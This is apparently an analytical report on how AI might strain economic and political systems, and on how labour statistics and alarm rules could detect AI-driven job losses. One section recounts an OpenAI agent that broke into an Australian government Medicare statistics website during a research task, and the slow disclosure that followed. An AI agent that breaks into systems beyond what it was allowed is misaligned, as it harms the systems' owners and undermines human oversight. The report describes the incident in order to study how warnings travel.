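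Critics also point out that political rights don't depend on having a job. Retired people do little paid work and are among the best-served voters in many democracies. A defender of the argument could answer that retirees live in states that still need workers, and that those workers have parents and expect to retire themselves. Nobody has seen how a democracy treats its citizens when it needs almost none of them to work.

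AI might strengthen citizens instead. If everyone had a capable AI adviser that served them faithfully, people could more easily understand laws, organise and expose corruption. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that such advisers would be enough, since companies and governments would have AI too and could afford far more of it. Owning a share of the AI economy, directly or through a public fund, could also let people keep some economic power without wages, as long as the government continued to respect their ownership.

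The disagreement is over how far elections and rights can survive if states no longer need their citizens economically. Past evidence can't settle this, because no state has ever been able to do without most of its workers. The argument also requires much more automation than exists now. The American federal government still gets most of its revenue from income and payroll taxes, so by that measure citizens have lost little leverage.

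In the illustration of the office worker displaced by AI, the government loses $24,000 in tax on the worker's wage and gains at most $12,600 in tax on the employer's profit. If this happened throughout the economy, a few large companies could supply much of the revenue that millions of workers supply today, and a threat by one of them to leave would influence the government more than a strike. The political system would have failed if people could still vote but the results no longer changed how the government treated them.

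### The likely order of strain

| Order | System | Strain by December 2026 | Point of breakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Finance | Distressed debt at some AI firms | Sound borrowers unconnected to AI can't get loans |
| 2 | Politics, through overload | Votes against data centres and rival bills | Decisions come too late or agencies can't enforce them |
| 3 | Unemployment insurance | No surge in claims, but many jobless people don't qualify | Eligible people wait months, or benefits end long before searches do |
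| 4 | National budgets | High debt, mostly for other reasons | Governments can't fund promised services at a bearable interest rate |
| 5 | Politics, through lost leverage | Little sign so far | Elections no longer affect how governments treat people |

The first and last places in this order are fairly certain. Finance comes first because lenders have already begun charging some AI borrowers more for credit, and lost leverage comes last because it requires AI to replace most human work. The order in between is much less certain. For example, California's budget could suffer from falling share prices before unemployment claims rise.

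The first system to come under strain may also not be the first to fail. Investors can absorb losses for years without a banking crisis, but the benefits system went from normal to overwhelmed within weeks in 2020. If companies suddenly used AI to replace large numbers of existing staff, unemployment insurance would probably fail first.

A financial crisis would again change the order in which systems fail. If lenders stopped paying for data centres, AI research would have less computing power and might slow down, which would give workers and governments more time. But the crisis would also cause ordinary layoffs, so benefits offices would receive more claims even if AI had taken no jobs.

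## Which data show economic damage, and how late?

A wave of layoffs would show up in American unemployment claims within about a week. A slowdown in hiring, which most of the early evidence on AI points to, takes much longer to detect. No American source is at once quick, nearly complete and detailed enough to show which occupations are shrinking, so researchers have to combine several.

### How long each source takes

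The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) bases its monthly jobs report on two surveys. In one, interviewers ask households who worked, who looked for work and what their jobs are. In the other, employers report how many people were on their payrolls. Both cover the week or pay period that includes the 12th of the month. The report for September 2026 was due on 2 October, about three weeks later, according to the calendar in Berger (2026), *High Frequency Labor Market Indicators (9/24)*. August's figures from JOLTS, the survey of job openings, hires and departures, were due on 29 September.

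The most complete count of jobs takes much longer. Employers report nearly all American jobs to the states when they pay unemployment insurance tax, and BLS turns those records into a quarterly census. The count for April to June 2026 was due on 2 December, five months after the quarter ended. BLS takes about seven months to publish how many jobs firms added by opening or growing and cut by shrinking or closing.

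Private companies publish data sooner. The payroll firm ADP estimates job growth every week, and Indeed tracks the vacancies posted on its job site. In Britain, official statisticians count employees using the payroll records that employers send to the tax authority each time they pay their staff.

| Source | What it measures | How often | Delay | Coverage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
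| Household survey | Work, job search, occupation | Monthly | 3 weeks | About 60,000 households | Too few people in small groups |
| Employer payroll survey | Jobs, hours, pay | Monthly | 3 weeks, then revisions | About 120,000 businesses and public bodies | No occupations or self-employed people |
| JOLTS | Openings, hires, quits, layoffs | Monthly | 4 to 5 weeks | About 21,000 workplaces | Few employers respond |
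| Quarterly census | Jobs and pay | Quarterly | 5 months | More than 95% of jobs | Late, with no occupations |
| Unemployment claims | People applying for and drawing benefits | Weekly | 5 days for new claims | People who apply | No sign of weak hiring |
| Census Bureau business survey | Whether firms use AI | Every two weeks | Weeks | About 1.2 million firms, in rotation | Use says little about jobs |
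| Layoff notices | Planned mass layoffs | As employers file them | Usually 60 days ahead | Mostly firms with 100 or more workers | Small or gradual cuts |
| ADP payrolls | Jobs and pay | Weekly and monthly | Days to weeks | Over 26 million workers | Its clients aren't a random sample |
| Indeed postings | Advertised vacancies | Daily | Days | Online advertisements | An advertisement isn't a hire |
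| Anthropic Economic Index | Tasks people bring to Claude | Daily sampling, occasional reports | Weeks to months | Claude users | Use isn't displacement |
| British payroll tax records | Employees and pay | Monthly | 2 to 3 weeks | Nearly all employees | No self-employed people |

Unemployment claims are the fastest official figure, but most graduates looking for a first job can't file them. Berger notes that in September 2026 new claims had stayed below 200,000 for a second week. They could have been just as low if firms had stopped hiring graduates altogether.

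Layoff notices are the only source in the table that comes before the damage. The federal Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act generally requires larger employers to give 60 days' warning of a mass layoff. A company that lets a few people go each month, or doesn't replace those who leave, may never have to file a notice.

The Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey tracks which firms have adopted AI. Its results depend heavily on wording. In late 2025 the bureau stopped asking whether firms used AI to produce goods or services and began asking whether they used it in any business function. The reported share of users jumped, although firms' actual use had probably changed little in those weeks. Adoption data become more useful when researchers can compare them with the same firms' later hiring and pay. At a Senate hearing in July 2026, Liya Palagashvili of the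 Mercatus Center recommended linking the two, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026).

Danish employers send detailed pay records to the tax authority. For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers about chatbots and linked the answers to those records. They found that the average effects on earnings and hours were close to zero, but they ran the surveys in 2023 and 2024, before firms had capable agents.

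### Revisions and missing answers

Many employers answer the payroll survey late, so BLS revises each month's figure twice as more replies arrive. Once a year it also corrects the level of employment against the quarterly census. In September 2025, its preliminary correction lowered the count for March 2025 by 911,000 jobs, or about 0.6%. This means BLS had overstated job growth over the previous year by about 76,000 jobs a month. The quarterly census can then change the expected correction, and Berger calls these changes "revisions to revisions".

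New firms cause part of the error. BLS can't survey a firm until it knows the firm exists, so it estimates the jobs at new firms with a model based on past patterns. If AI lets founders start companies with far fewer employees, that model will overcount jobs until census data are available to correct it.

Fewer people and firms now respond at all. In the early 2010s, about nine in ten eligible households took part in the household survey, but by 2025 fewer than seven in ten did. For JOLTS, only about a third of employers respond. A smaller sample makes the results noisier, and it also biases them if the people who don't answer differ from those who do:

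bias = share who don't respond × (rate among respondents − rate among the rest)

If 30% of people don't respond to a survey, and unemployment is 5% among those who do and 8% among those who don't, the survey understates unemployment by 0.9 percentage points. A larger sample with the same response rate wouldn't reduce this bias. Statisticians try to correct it by giving more weight to groups that respond less, such as young men, but this works only if the young men who answer resemble those who don't. A steady bias cancels out when one year is compared with the next, but a growing bias can hide a real rise in unemployment.

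In Britain, the response rate for the Labour Force Survey fell to about 17% in 2023. The Office for National Statistics suspended its usual unemployment estimates that October and relied for a time on tax records and benefit claims.

Politics can interrupt the data too. During the federal shutdown of autumn 2025, nobody carried out the October household survey, so the United States has no official unemployment rate for that month. Two months earlier, President Trump fired the head of BLS on the day of a jobs report with large downward revisions. Berger thinks the risk of political tampering with the statistical agencies is still rising.

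### How large must a change be to stand out?

National unemployment figures are fairly precise, but warnings about AI concern small groups, such as recent graduates or young programmers. Suppose a survey reaches 1,500 people in such a group and finds that 6% are unemployed. Another random sample of 1,500 would give a slightly different figure. The standard error measures the typical size of that chance variation:

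standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n) = √(0.06 × 0.94 / 1,500) ≈ 0.6 percentage points

Here p is the unemployment rate and n is the number of respondents. To judge whether unemployment has risen, a researcher compares two samples, and both vary by chance. The standard error of the difference is therefore larger by a factor of √2, or about 0.87 points. By the usual 95% standard, a change has to be about twice that to stand out:

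smallest notable change = 1.96 × 0.87 ≈ 1.7 percentage points

Unemployment in the group would have to rise from 6% to about 7.7%, an increase of more than a quarter, for a survey to detect the change. A survey would detect a true rise of exactly 1.7 points only about half the time, because half of all estimates fall below the true figure by chance. The true rise would have to be about 2.4 points for a survey to detect it four times in five.

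Real surveys are usually somewhat less precise than this. To save money, interviewers visit groups of neighbouring households, whose members tend to resemble one another and so provide less information than the same number of people chosen independently. If this increases the variance by half, the threshold rises from 1.7 to 2.1 points.

The American household survey interviews the same households over several months, so about three-quarters of the sample stays the same from one month to the next. This overlap makes short-term changes easier to detect, but it also means that three months of data on a group contain much less than three times the information in one month.

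Noise can delay detection of a gradual change by more than publication does. If unemployment in the group rose by 0.2 points a month, it would take more than eight months to reach the 1.7-point threshold, while the figures come out after three weeks. Detecting a half-point change would require about 17,000 respondents in each sample. Payroll and tax records are valuable here because they cover millions of people.

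### How BLS sorts occupations by exposure

In August 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) gave researchers a common way to group occupations by how much AI could affect them. The categories, described in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (2026), combine five existing sources. Some rate what AI could do in theory, and others record what people use it for. BLS converted the scores to percentile ranks, so an occupation at the 90th percentile scores higher than about 90% of the others. It estimated missing values, then used a clustering method to group occupations with similar ranks into four categories.

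A researcher can add these categories to the household survey and compare unemployment or hours across them. Results can depend on which exposure measure a study uses, so a standard official measure also makes it harder for researchers to pick whichever measure gives the most striking result.

But the categories can't show that exposure is rising, because they only rank occupations against one another. Suppose AI can do 10% of one occupation's tasks and 20% of another's, and a year later it can do 40% and 80%. Both occupations have become four times as exposed, but their ranking hasn't changed.

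BLS also warns that the categories don't estimate how likely firms are to adopt AI or replace workers, and don't separate AI that takes over a task from AI that helps a person do it. The theoretical sources describe AI as it was by mid-2023, and most of the five cover only language models, not images or video. All five also treat an occupation's tasks as independent, but a law office might use AI for nearly all its drafting and still need every lawyer because lawyers have to appear in court.

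The Bureau of Labor Statistics' ten-year employment forecasts give even less warning of faster AI progress. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections* says they assume that technology and productivity will advance roughly as they have in the past, with cautious adjustments where the agency finds convincing evidence of a change. That suits forecasts meant for career advice and training plans, but a sudden acceleration would appear in them only after other data had revealed it.

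### What Anthropic can see in its usage data

AI companies can see people handing work to AI before employers change their payrolls. Anthropic wants its Economic Index, a regular study of how people use Claude, to help provide an "early warning signal" of disruption. Anthropic's software samples conversations, matches each one to a work task and links the task to the occupation it usually belongs to. Claude also answers a fixed set of questions about each conversation, including how complex the task was, how much Claude decided for itself and whether it succeeded. Anthropic describes these answers as a leading indicator of AI's economic effects.

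Earlier editions of the index used samples from a single week. In June, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had begun to sample continuously, so it can track use by the hour and pick up changes faster than any official survey could. Conversations about tax were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the American filing deadline, as on an average day in May. They remained about as common on the 15th and dropped sharply on the 16th.

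Everyone knew why people were asking about tax, though. If requests to draft contracts rose eightfold, the index would look much the same whether law firms had stopped hiring juniors, juniors had started using Claude, or people who had never been able to afford a lawyer were writing their own contracts.

The task in a conversation doesn't reveal the user's job. Managers made up 23% of the people who answered Anthropic's survey, but management tasks accounted for only 4% of Claude sessions, probably because managers use Claude for other things. Most tasks are also rare, so a few customers could cause a large percentage change in one of them. Anthropic reported in the January 2026 edition that the ten most common tasks made up 24% of sampled conversations, and about 3,000 others made up the rest.

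Anthropic's market share also affects the index. If many programmers moved to a rival's model, recorded coding would fall even though AI was doing just as much of it. The index covers software that connects directly to Anthropic, so it probably misses many businesses that reach Claude through a cloud provider.

Anthropic (2026) launched a survey in April to learn what happens outside conversations with Claude. Each month, Anthropic invites a new random group of people with personal accounts at least two weeks old and asks about changes in their work, hiring at their organisation and what they expect over the next year. For the first results, it linked about 9,700 people's answers to their use of Claude.

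One in ten thought it likely or very likely that they would lose their job within a year. More than a third thought the chance that a junior colleague would lose theirs was above 60%. Such answers could reflect plans that have not yet affected any payroll, but they are guesses, and those about other people's jobs are especially hard to check.

The respondents also differ greatly from the workforce. About 30% worked in computer and mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of employed Americans, and only 12% were women. Weighting can correct part of this difference. If 20% of the computer workers and 8% of everyone else expected to lose their jobs, the raw average would be 11.6%, but counting computer workers as only 4% of the total would lower it to 8.5%. Weighting can't add people who don't use Claude, including many whose employers might replace them with it. Because the survey invites different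 people each month, a change in the answers may also come from a change in who uses Claude.

### People and work that the data miss

Someone who never gets a first job is missing from payroll records and usually from benefit claims. The household survey can still include them, and Fairlie and Wu used it to count "sidelined" graduates.

Freelancers are missing from payroll data as well. The household survey includes them, but a translator who has lost nine of ten clients still counts as employed if they did one hour of paid work in the survey week. At the July hearing, Palagashvili also asked for a timely measure of one-person businesses. A rise in their number could be good or bad news, because some people start a business because they see an opportunity and others because nobody will hire them.

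A firm that adopts AI can also cause damage in another country. If an American insurer replaces a call centre in Manila with AI, the job losses appear only in Philippine data. If it instead moves its American claims department to Manila, a researcher who sees only the American figures might blame AI for the lost jobs, because claims work is exposed to AI.

Vacancies that firms never advertise are even harder to count. JOLTS includes an opening only if the employer is actively recruiting and someone could start within 30 days. When an accountant retires and the firm gives the work to an AI agent, JOLTS records a departure but no opening. It would record the same thing if the firm didn't replace the accountant because it had lost a client.

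Jobs can also get worse without disappearing. A translator who used to write whole texts may now correct machine drafts for less money, and official data would still show an employed translator. A fall in pay or hours would give some indication, but it has many possible causes. No regular survey measures whether junior staff still get the practice they need for promotion.

### Should employers report what AI does to jobs?

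Requiring employers to report when AI has changed their staffing could fill these gaps. Existing counts suggest that their answers would depend heavily on how the question is asked. The table combines figures from Giella (2026), *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*, and National Law Review's *New York Bill Could Create the Nation's First System* (2026). The figures include counts by the layoff tracker SkillSyncer, the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, and the pollster Gallup.

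| Source | What it counts | Share linked to AI |
|---|---|---|
| SkillSyncer, up to July 2026 | Layoff events it has recorded | 56% |
| Challenger, January to November 2026 | Job cuts that employers announce | 21% |
| Gallup, June 2026 | Laid-off workers who call AI the main reason | 1% |
| New York State, first year of its rule | Official layoff notices that cite AI | None |

These figures conflict less than they seem to. Challenger's 21% represents 142,393 jobs, or about 13,000 a month, while American employers lay off or dismiss more than 1.5 million people in a typical month. Announced cuts linked to AI are therefore less than 1% of that total, close to Gallup's figure. Small companies usually don't announce their cuts, so a count of announcements gives large technology companies far too much weight.

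Employers also have reasons to overstate or understate AI's role in job cuts. Citing AI can make cuts look like progress to investors, even if weak sales caused them. Oracle told its investors in June 2026 that adopting AI had led to job cuts, after its workforce had fallen by about 21,000 in a year. But companies have a reason to say less about AI in a layoff notice, because it goes to the state and to the people losing their jobs. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer, told Giella that without clear guidance on what counts, "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox".

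Lawmakers have continued to add reporting rules all the same.

| Measure | What employers must or would report | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New York layoff notices | Whether layoffs are related to AI | In force since 2025 |
| Connecticut Public Act 26-15 | Whether layoffs are connected to AI or other new technology | In force since October 2026 |
| California SB 951 | Mass layoffs, relocations or terminations that AI causes | Signed in September 2026, in force from July 2027 |
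| New York AI Labor Information Act | Yearly estimates of AI's effect on hiring, job losses, hours and unfilled posts | Passed in June 2026, with a year-end deadline for the governor's decision |
| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | AI-related layoffs, to the federal Labor Department | Before Congress |
| AI Workforce PREPARE Act | Whether AI was a factor in a mass layoff | Before Congress |

California's law also requires a public summary of displacement every quarter. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it along with other laws on AI at work, according to ABC News' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). The two federal bills will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends in early January 2027. Besides the layoff rule, the PREPARE Act would add questions about AI to federal surveys and encourage companies to share data on adoption.

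New York's pending bill would go furthest, because it also covers hiring. The text published by the New York State Senate would apply to businesses with more than 50 employees and to any publicly traded company that operates in the state. Reports would be due by 1 March each year, and penalties could reach $500 a day. Governor Kathy Hochul had taken no public position on the bill by late July. She vetoed another AI bill in November (Campbell, 2026, *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*), but partly on free-speech grounds, so that veto is a poor guide to her decision on this one.

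Even this bill could miss much of the slowdown in hiring. An earlier version from the New York State Senate counts only posts "previously filled" that a business has decided not to fill because of AI. A growing firm that would once have created ten junior posts and now creates none would have nothing to report under that item. According to the New York State Senate, the state's labour department would design the standard forms and could add requirements, so it could close this gap later.

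Critics doubt that employers can answer the main question. David Kertai of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation told the National Law Review that most AI tools raise productivity instead of directly replacing people, which makes AI's part in a job cut ambiguous. Suppose a firm's sales fall by 10% in the year it adopts AI, and it doesn't replace 20 people who leave. A manager could honestly report either 20 jobs lost "in part" to AI or none. Kevin Frazier, of the University of Texas School of Law, worries that adding up such answers would mislead lawmakers, and suggests that New York seek timelier data from AI companies. Their data would show what firms use AI for, but not who lost work as a result.

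Asking employers for facts instead of causes would avoid much of this. American employers already report each worker's earnings to their state every quarter, usually without saying what job the worker does. Palagashvili wants them to add the occupation. Researchers could then see which jobs were shrinking, compare firms that use AI with similar firms that don't, and include jobs that were never advertised. But quarterly records take months to arrive, so they would be better for confirming damage than for warning of it early.

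## How could a warning system tell a real break from noise?

A warning system needs several independent measures, a normal range for each, and an alarm rule that nobody can change after seeing the data. Even then, most of its alarms could be false, because real breaks are rare. False alarms are tolerable if the first responses take little time and money. The system also needs to send its alarms to someone who can act on them.

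### From coding agents to benefit claims

Suppose a labour ministry worries that stronger coding agents will lead firms to stop hiring junior programmers. It first has to define what would count as a break in the labour market. If 80% of new computing graduates who look for work normally find a job within six months, the ministry might define a break as that share falling below 60% for two quarters in a row. These numbers are invented, and the definition is open to argument because it counts a graduate who becomes a shop manager as placed. A ministry that cared about careers would count only jobs that use the degree, and would therefore record more breaks.

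The next step is to choose measures along the path from cause to damage.

| Step | Measure | Another possible cause of a change |
|---|---|---|
| Agents improve | Length of programming tasks they finish | Easier test tasks |
| Firms adopt them | Share of software firms using coding agents | New survey wording |
| Firms seek fewer juniors | Junior share of programming vacancies | New job titles |
| Firms hire fewer juniors | Programmers aged 22 to 25 on payrolls | Fewer people trained |
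| Searches get longer | Months that new graduates spend looking | A recession |
| Claims rise | Benefit claims by former software staff | One large firm's collapse |

The order of changes in the job market, and which jobs they affect, help identify the cause. If AI agents are responsible, junior vacancies should fall before job searches lengthen, and they should fall further than senior vacancies. A recession is more likely if vacancies for senior programmers and for nurses drop in the same months as junior vacancies. Unemployment claims change last and might not rise at all, since most people looking for a first job can't file one, so low claims should not be used to dismiss a warning from the earlier measures.

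The ministry then needs a baseline. It could remove the seasonal pattern from the junior share of vacancies and express each month's shortfall in standard deviations, the usual size of a monthly wobble:

x(t) = (normal share − actual share) / standard deviation

If the share is normally 20% and the standard deviation is one percentage point, a month at 18.5% gives an x of 1.5.

The normal share is hard to choose. According to Berger, job postings on Indeed rose above their year-earlier level in September 2026 for the first time in almost four years, so a baseline from late 2026 would not start during a steep fall. But if AI has already reduced junior hiring, that baseline would include the reduction in the normal share. A baseline from 2021 would include the pandemic hiring boom. The ministry could run the test with two baselines and publish both results. It should not update the baseline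 every month, because a steady decline would then soon look normal.

### Adding up small deviations

One weak month proves little, but six slightly weak months in a row are informative. The cumulative-sum test, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, keeps a running total of the deviations:

S(t) = max(0, S(t − 1) + x(t) − k)

S starts at zero, and the ministry raises the alarm when S exceeds a limit, h. Subtracting the allowance k every month stops ordinary variation from piling up. S can't fall below zero, so several good years can't build up a negative total that would hide later damage.

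With k = 0.5 and h = 4, S grows by 0.5 a month if the junior share drops by one standard deviation and stays there. It reaches 4 in the eighth month and trips the alarm in the ninth, when it exceeds 4. A drop of two standard deviations trips the alarm in the third month. A drop of half a standard deviation adds nothing to S, so only chance variation would trip the alarm.

*Statistical Process Control* (2026), a set of lecture slides from the University of the Aegean, recommends setting k to half the shift that the designer wants to detect. A higher h causes fewer false alarms but slows detection. The usual measure of performance, according to the statistical software company SAS, is the average number of observations before an alarm, which should be high when nothing has changed and low after a real shift. The table gives standard values for monthly data with k = 0.5, assuming that the variation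 is normally distributed and that each month is independent of the last.

| h | Average time to a false alarm | Average delay after a shift of one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 years | 6.4 months |
| 4 | 28 years | 8.4 months |
| 5 | 78 years | 10.4 months |

Economic data violate the second assumption because one weak month tends to follow another, so false alarms would come sooner than the table shows. They also become more frequent as more series are watched. A ministry that watched 40 unrelated occupations with h = 4 would get a false alarm about every eight months.

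### Why a good alarm is often wrong

Suppose breaks occur in 2% of months, and a warning system detects 80% of them but also gives a false alarm in 5% of months without a break. Over 1,000 months, it would catch 16 of the 20 breaks and give 49 false alarms in the other 980 months. Only 16 of its 65 alarms, or about 25%, would be for real breaks.

Catching every break would raise that figure only to 29%, while cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% would raise it to 62%. When breaks are rare, a designer gains most by reducing false alarms, and adding a second measure is often the easiest way to do that. The next table assumes that the second measure is as good as the first.

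| Alarm rule | Breaks caught, out of 20 | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One measure | 16 | 49 | 25% |
| Either of two independent measures | 19 | 96 | 17% |
| Both of two independent measures | 13 | 2 | 84% |
| Both, when they share half their false alarms | 13 | 25 | 34% |

Requiring both measures makes the alarm far more reliable but misses seven breaks instead of four. Most of the gain disappears if the measures tend to go wrong together. Junior vacancies and graduates' search times come from different sources, so a bad sample in one won't affect the other. But a rise in interest rates could move both by weakening hiring, and the ministry would then wrongly attribute the change to AI. To guard against that, it could require the gap between junior and senior programmers to widen as well.

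### The Sahm rule and its false alarm

The best-known alarm in economics is the Sahm rule, named after the economist Claudia Sahm. It signals a recession when the three-month average of American unemployment rises at least 0.5 percentage points above its low of the previous 12 months. Sahm designed it to start a response, and the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Direct Stimulus Payments to Individuals* (2019) summarises a plan in which crossing the threshold would automatically trigger payments to individuals worth 0.7% of GDP in the first year. On past data, the rule would have signalled every recession in 50 years without a false alarm.

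The jobs report for July 2024 triggered the Sahm rule. Sahm said the same day that the country did not seem to be in a recession (Daniel, 2024, *This recession indicator is flashing red, but the 'Sahm Rule' creator says*), and none followed. She explained in a column quoted by Fortune (2024) that the rule can't distinguish fewer jobs from more people looking for work, and immigration had added many jobseekers. If the payment plan had been law, the government would have sent out roughly $200 billion in response to a false alarm.

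The July rise was also very close to the 0.5-point threshold. *Has the Recession Started?* (2024), by the economists Pascal Michaillat and Emmanuel Saez, put it at 0.49 points. Employ America, a research group, objected to treating one side of 0.5 as safe and the other as dangerous when rounding could decide which side a month fell on.

Michaillat and Saez proposed using job vacancies as well as unemployment. Their indicator is the smaller of the rise in the unemployment rate and the fall in the vacancy rate. If unemployment has risen by 0.6 points but vacancies have fallen by only 0.1, the indicator is 0.1. Since both have to move, a random blip in one is less likely to trigger an alarm, and the threshold could drop to 0.3 without any false alarms between 1960 and 2022. The average delay in detecting a recession fell from 2.7 months to 1.2. *Recession Detection in Japan using Labor Market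 Data* (2026) found that this combination also produced fewer false alarms than the Sahm rule in Japan.

When many indicators are tested, some will fit past data partly by luck, so a perfect record is weaker evidence than it sounds. In *Learning to Detect Recessions from Pseudo-out-of-sample Tests*, Michaillat (2025) built 95,832 indicators from unemployment and vacancies. Of these, 1,028 identified all 15 American recessions since 1929 without a mistake, and none of them used unemployment alone. To check for luck, Michaillat chose rules using only the data available at earlier dates and tested them on what came next. These rules gave a first warning of all six recessions since 1978, on average 5.2 months before the official announcement, but they also gave a false alarm during the slowdown of 2023 and 2024. The rules that had given the earliest first warnings in the past did worst on new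 data.

Designers of an alarm for economic breaks caused by AI have no confirmed case to learn from, so they can't tune the threshold to past data on such breaks. They have to set it in advance and test it on simulated data or on older shocks, such as the collapse in technology hiring after 2000.

The Sahm rule would be a poor detector of AI displacement. If unemployment rose by 0.04 points every month, it would never be more than 0.48 points above its 12-month low, so the rule, which triggers at 0.5, would miss a rise of 2.4 points over five years. A cumulative-sum test with a fixed baseline would detect that rise. The Sahm indicator stood at 0.00 on 13 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *US recession gauges show no alarms across four measures in November* (2026). That is good news about the national economy, but it doesn't rule out job losses among young programmers, who are too few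 to move the indicator.

### Testing for weakness without waiting for a signal

In a bank stress test, regulators invent a severe recession and calculate how much each bank would lose in it, so the test doesn't depend on detecting anything. In 2009 the Federal Reserve tested the 19 largest American banks and told ten of them to raise a total of about $75 billion in capital. The government had promised to supply whatever they couldn't raise from investors, which is probably one reason publishing the bad results calmed people instead of starting a panic.

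These tests fail when regulators leave out the danger that matters. In July 2010 Ireland's two largest banks passed a European test, and four months later Ireland needed an international rescue, largely because of its banks. The test assumed no losses on most of the government bonds that banks held, although investors were already worried about several governments' debts.

A benefits agency could run the same kind of test now. It would assume that junior hiring halves and claims double for 18 months, then work out how long claimants would wait for payment and when the money would run out. This would show how much notice the agency needs, though not whether the scenario will happen. Even an accurate alarm won't help if it comes too late for the agency to hire and train staff.

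### Do systems slow down before they tip?

Some researchers have looked for a warning sign that would work in almost any system. Near certain tipping points, a system takes longer to recover from small shocks, which they call critical slowing down. In the simplest version, part of each month's disturbance carries over into the next:

x(t) = φ × x(t − 1) + new shock

If φ is 0.5, half of a disturbance is left after a month. If φ rises to 0.9, nine-tenths is left, so shocks overlap more and the variance of x becomes about four times as large. In theory, an analyst could watch for rising variance, or a rising correlation between consecutive months, without understanding the system.

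The idea has done badly outside simulations. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues, 2026) studied ten honeybee colonies, five of which collapsed after a mite infestation. Its colony models do slow down before collapse, but the signal took about 1,600 days of simulated data to become clear. For the real hives, it scored each indicator by how often it would rank a colony that collapsed as more at risk than one that survived, so 0.5 is chance. Variance scored 0.32 on daily data and 0.53 on readings taken every 20 minutes. A fall in average temperature did best, at 0.57 and 0.66. Ten hives are too few to give precise scores, but the result agrees with a larger study of nine lakes, *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data* (O'Brien, Deb and colleagues, 2023), which found that most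 indicators did no better than chance and that few of the abrupt changes were true tipping points.

Guttal, Raghavendra and colleagues (2016), in *Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical*, found no critical slowing down before major crashes in five American and European stock markets, but variance did rise. In 115 years of data on the Dow Jones index, there were 16 periods of strongly rising variance. These included warnings before all four of the largest crashes, but seven were false alarms. The timing was also poor. One warning began in December 1995, more than four years before the crash of 2000, and the index more than doubled in between.

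A warning system can also raise false alarms. *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis* (Jäger and Füllsack, 2019) identifies classes of systems that always show the warning signs although they have no tipping point. Unemployment can produce the same kind of false alarm. In the steady-state model of unemployment, φ equals 1 − s − f. If job losses (s) stay at 1.5% a month and job finding (f) falls from 30% to 24%, φ rises from 0.685 to 0.745. Unemployment then recovers more slowly from every shock, but it is not approaching a tipping point. The ministry would learn more, and sooner, by measuring f directly.

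The theory also applies only when pressure builds slowly. A new model that thousands of firms can start using in the same week is closer to a sudden shock, which can cause an abrupt change with no slowing beforehand.

### How slowly a warning can travel

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent working on a question about medical spending broke into an Australian government website that publishes Medicare statistics. The agent took no personal information, and the deputy prime minister called the data "not particularly sensitive". Documents released in parliament show how long news of the breach took to spread, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the dates.

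| Date (Australian time) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the site | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff find the email in a daily check | 84 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of it | 92 |

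OpenAI knew about the breach for at least 38 of the 92 days. A detector that worked twice as fast would have saved up to 27 days, while a telephone call on 12 August to someone with authority could have saved 38 with almost no effort. Australia's security agencies had not noticed the breach, and the government announced an inquiry into why, according to Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026). Even after the email, officials weren't confident they knew what the agent had done until OpenAI briefed them on 22 September. OpenAI has since introduced a framework for tracking and disclosing such incidents.

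An alarm about junior hiring could stall in the same way, and more easily, because it would not involve a break-in. A statistician might notice the drop in hiring, put it in a quarterly bulletin and assume the benefits agency reads it. The system should name the official who receives the alarm, set a deadline for sending it, and require a reply. If no reply comes within a day, the sender should contact that official's superior.

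### Earlier notice from AI companies

Company records can give earlier warning because they cover the start of the causal chain. Suppose a company finds, three months before release, that its next model can do a week of a junior programmer's work. After the release, software firms take six months to change their recruitment, and the cumulative-sum test takes about eight more to detect the fall in vacancies. The ministry then gets its alarm about 17 months after the company first had reason to expect the fall.

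The company's information is weak evidence of damage, since firms might respond to better agents by hiring more people. It can still make a later alarm more believable. If it raises the monthly chance of a break from 2% to 10%, the same alarm that was right 25% of the time is now right 64% of the time:

(0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 0.64

The ministry could agree in advance to lower the alarm threshold, h, from 4 to 3 whenever companies report a large acceleration. The alarm would then come about two months earlier.

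Chan and colleagues also recommend combining company metrics, because each has its own weaknesses. For example, they would worry if AI took a larger part in high-stakes decisions while reviewers were finding more defects in its work. They would have companies share figures confidentially with governments, including cases in which AI systems undermined people's control. Anthropic says it is an open question which measures of AI research could warn of recursive self-improvement. Neither set of measures covers junior hiring, so a labour ministry would still have to connect them to hiring on its own.

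### What an alarm should start

An alarm that is right a quarter of the time can still be worth obeying. If p is the chance that the break is real, a response is worthwhile when

p > cost of the response / harm it would prevent in a real break

Hiring extra claims staff might cost $5 million and prevent $50 million of harm from late payments. That makes sense if the probability that the break is real is above 10%, so a single measure is enough. A wage subsidy that costs $1 billion and would prevent $2 billion of harm needs a probability above 50%, so the ministry should wait for a second independent measure. This suggests requiring more evidence for responses that cost more relative to the harm they would prevent.

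| Evidence | Response |
|---|---|
| Companies report faster research | Survey young jobseekers more often and draft a staffing plan |
| Junior vacancies trip the alarm | Hire and train claims staff |
| Search times trip it too | Open benefits to graduates with no work history and subsidise first jobs |
| The labour market meets the definition of a break | Fund larger payments and consider limits on adoption |

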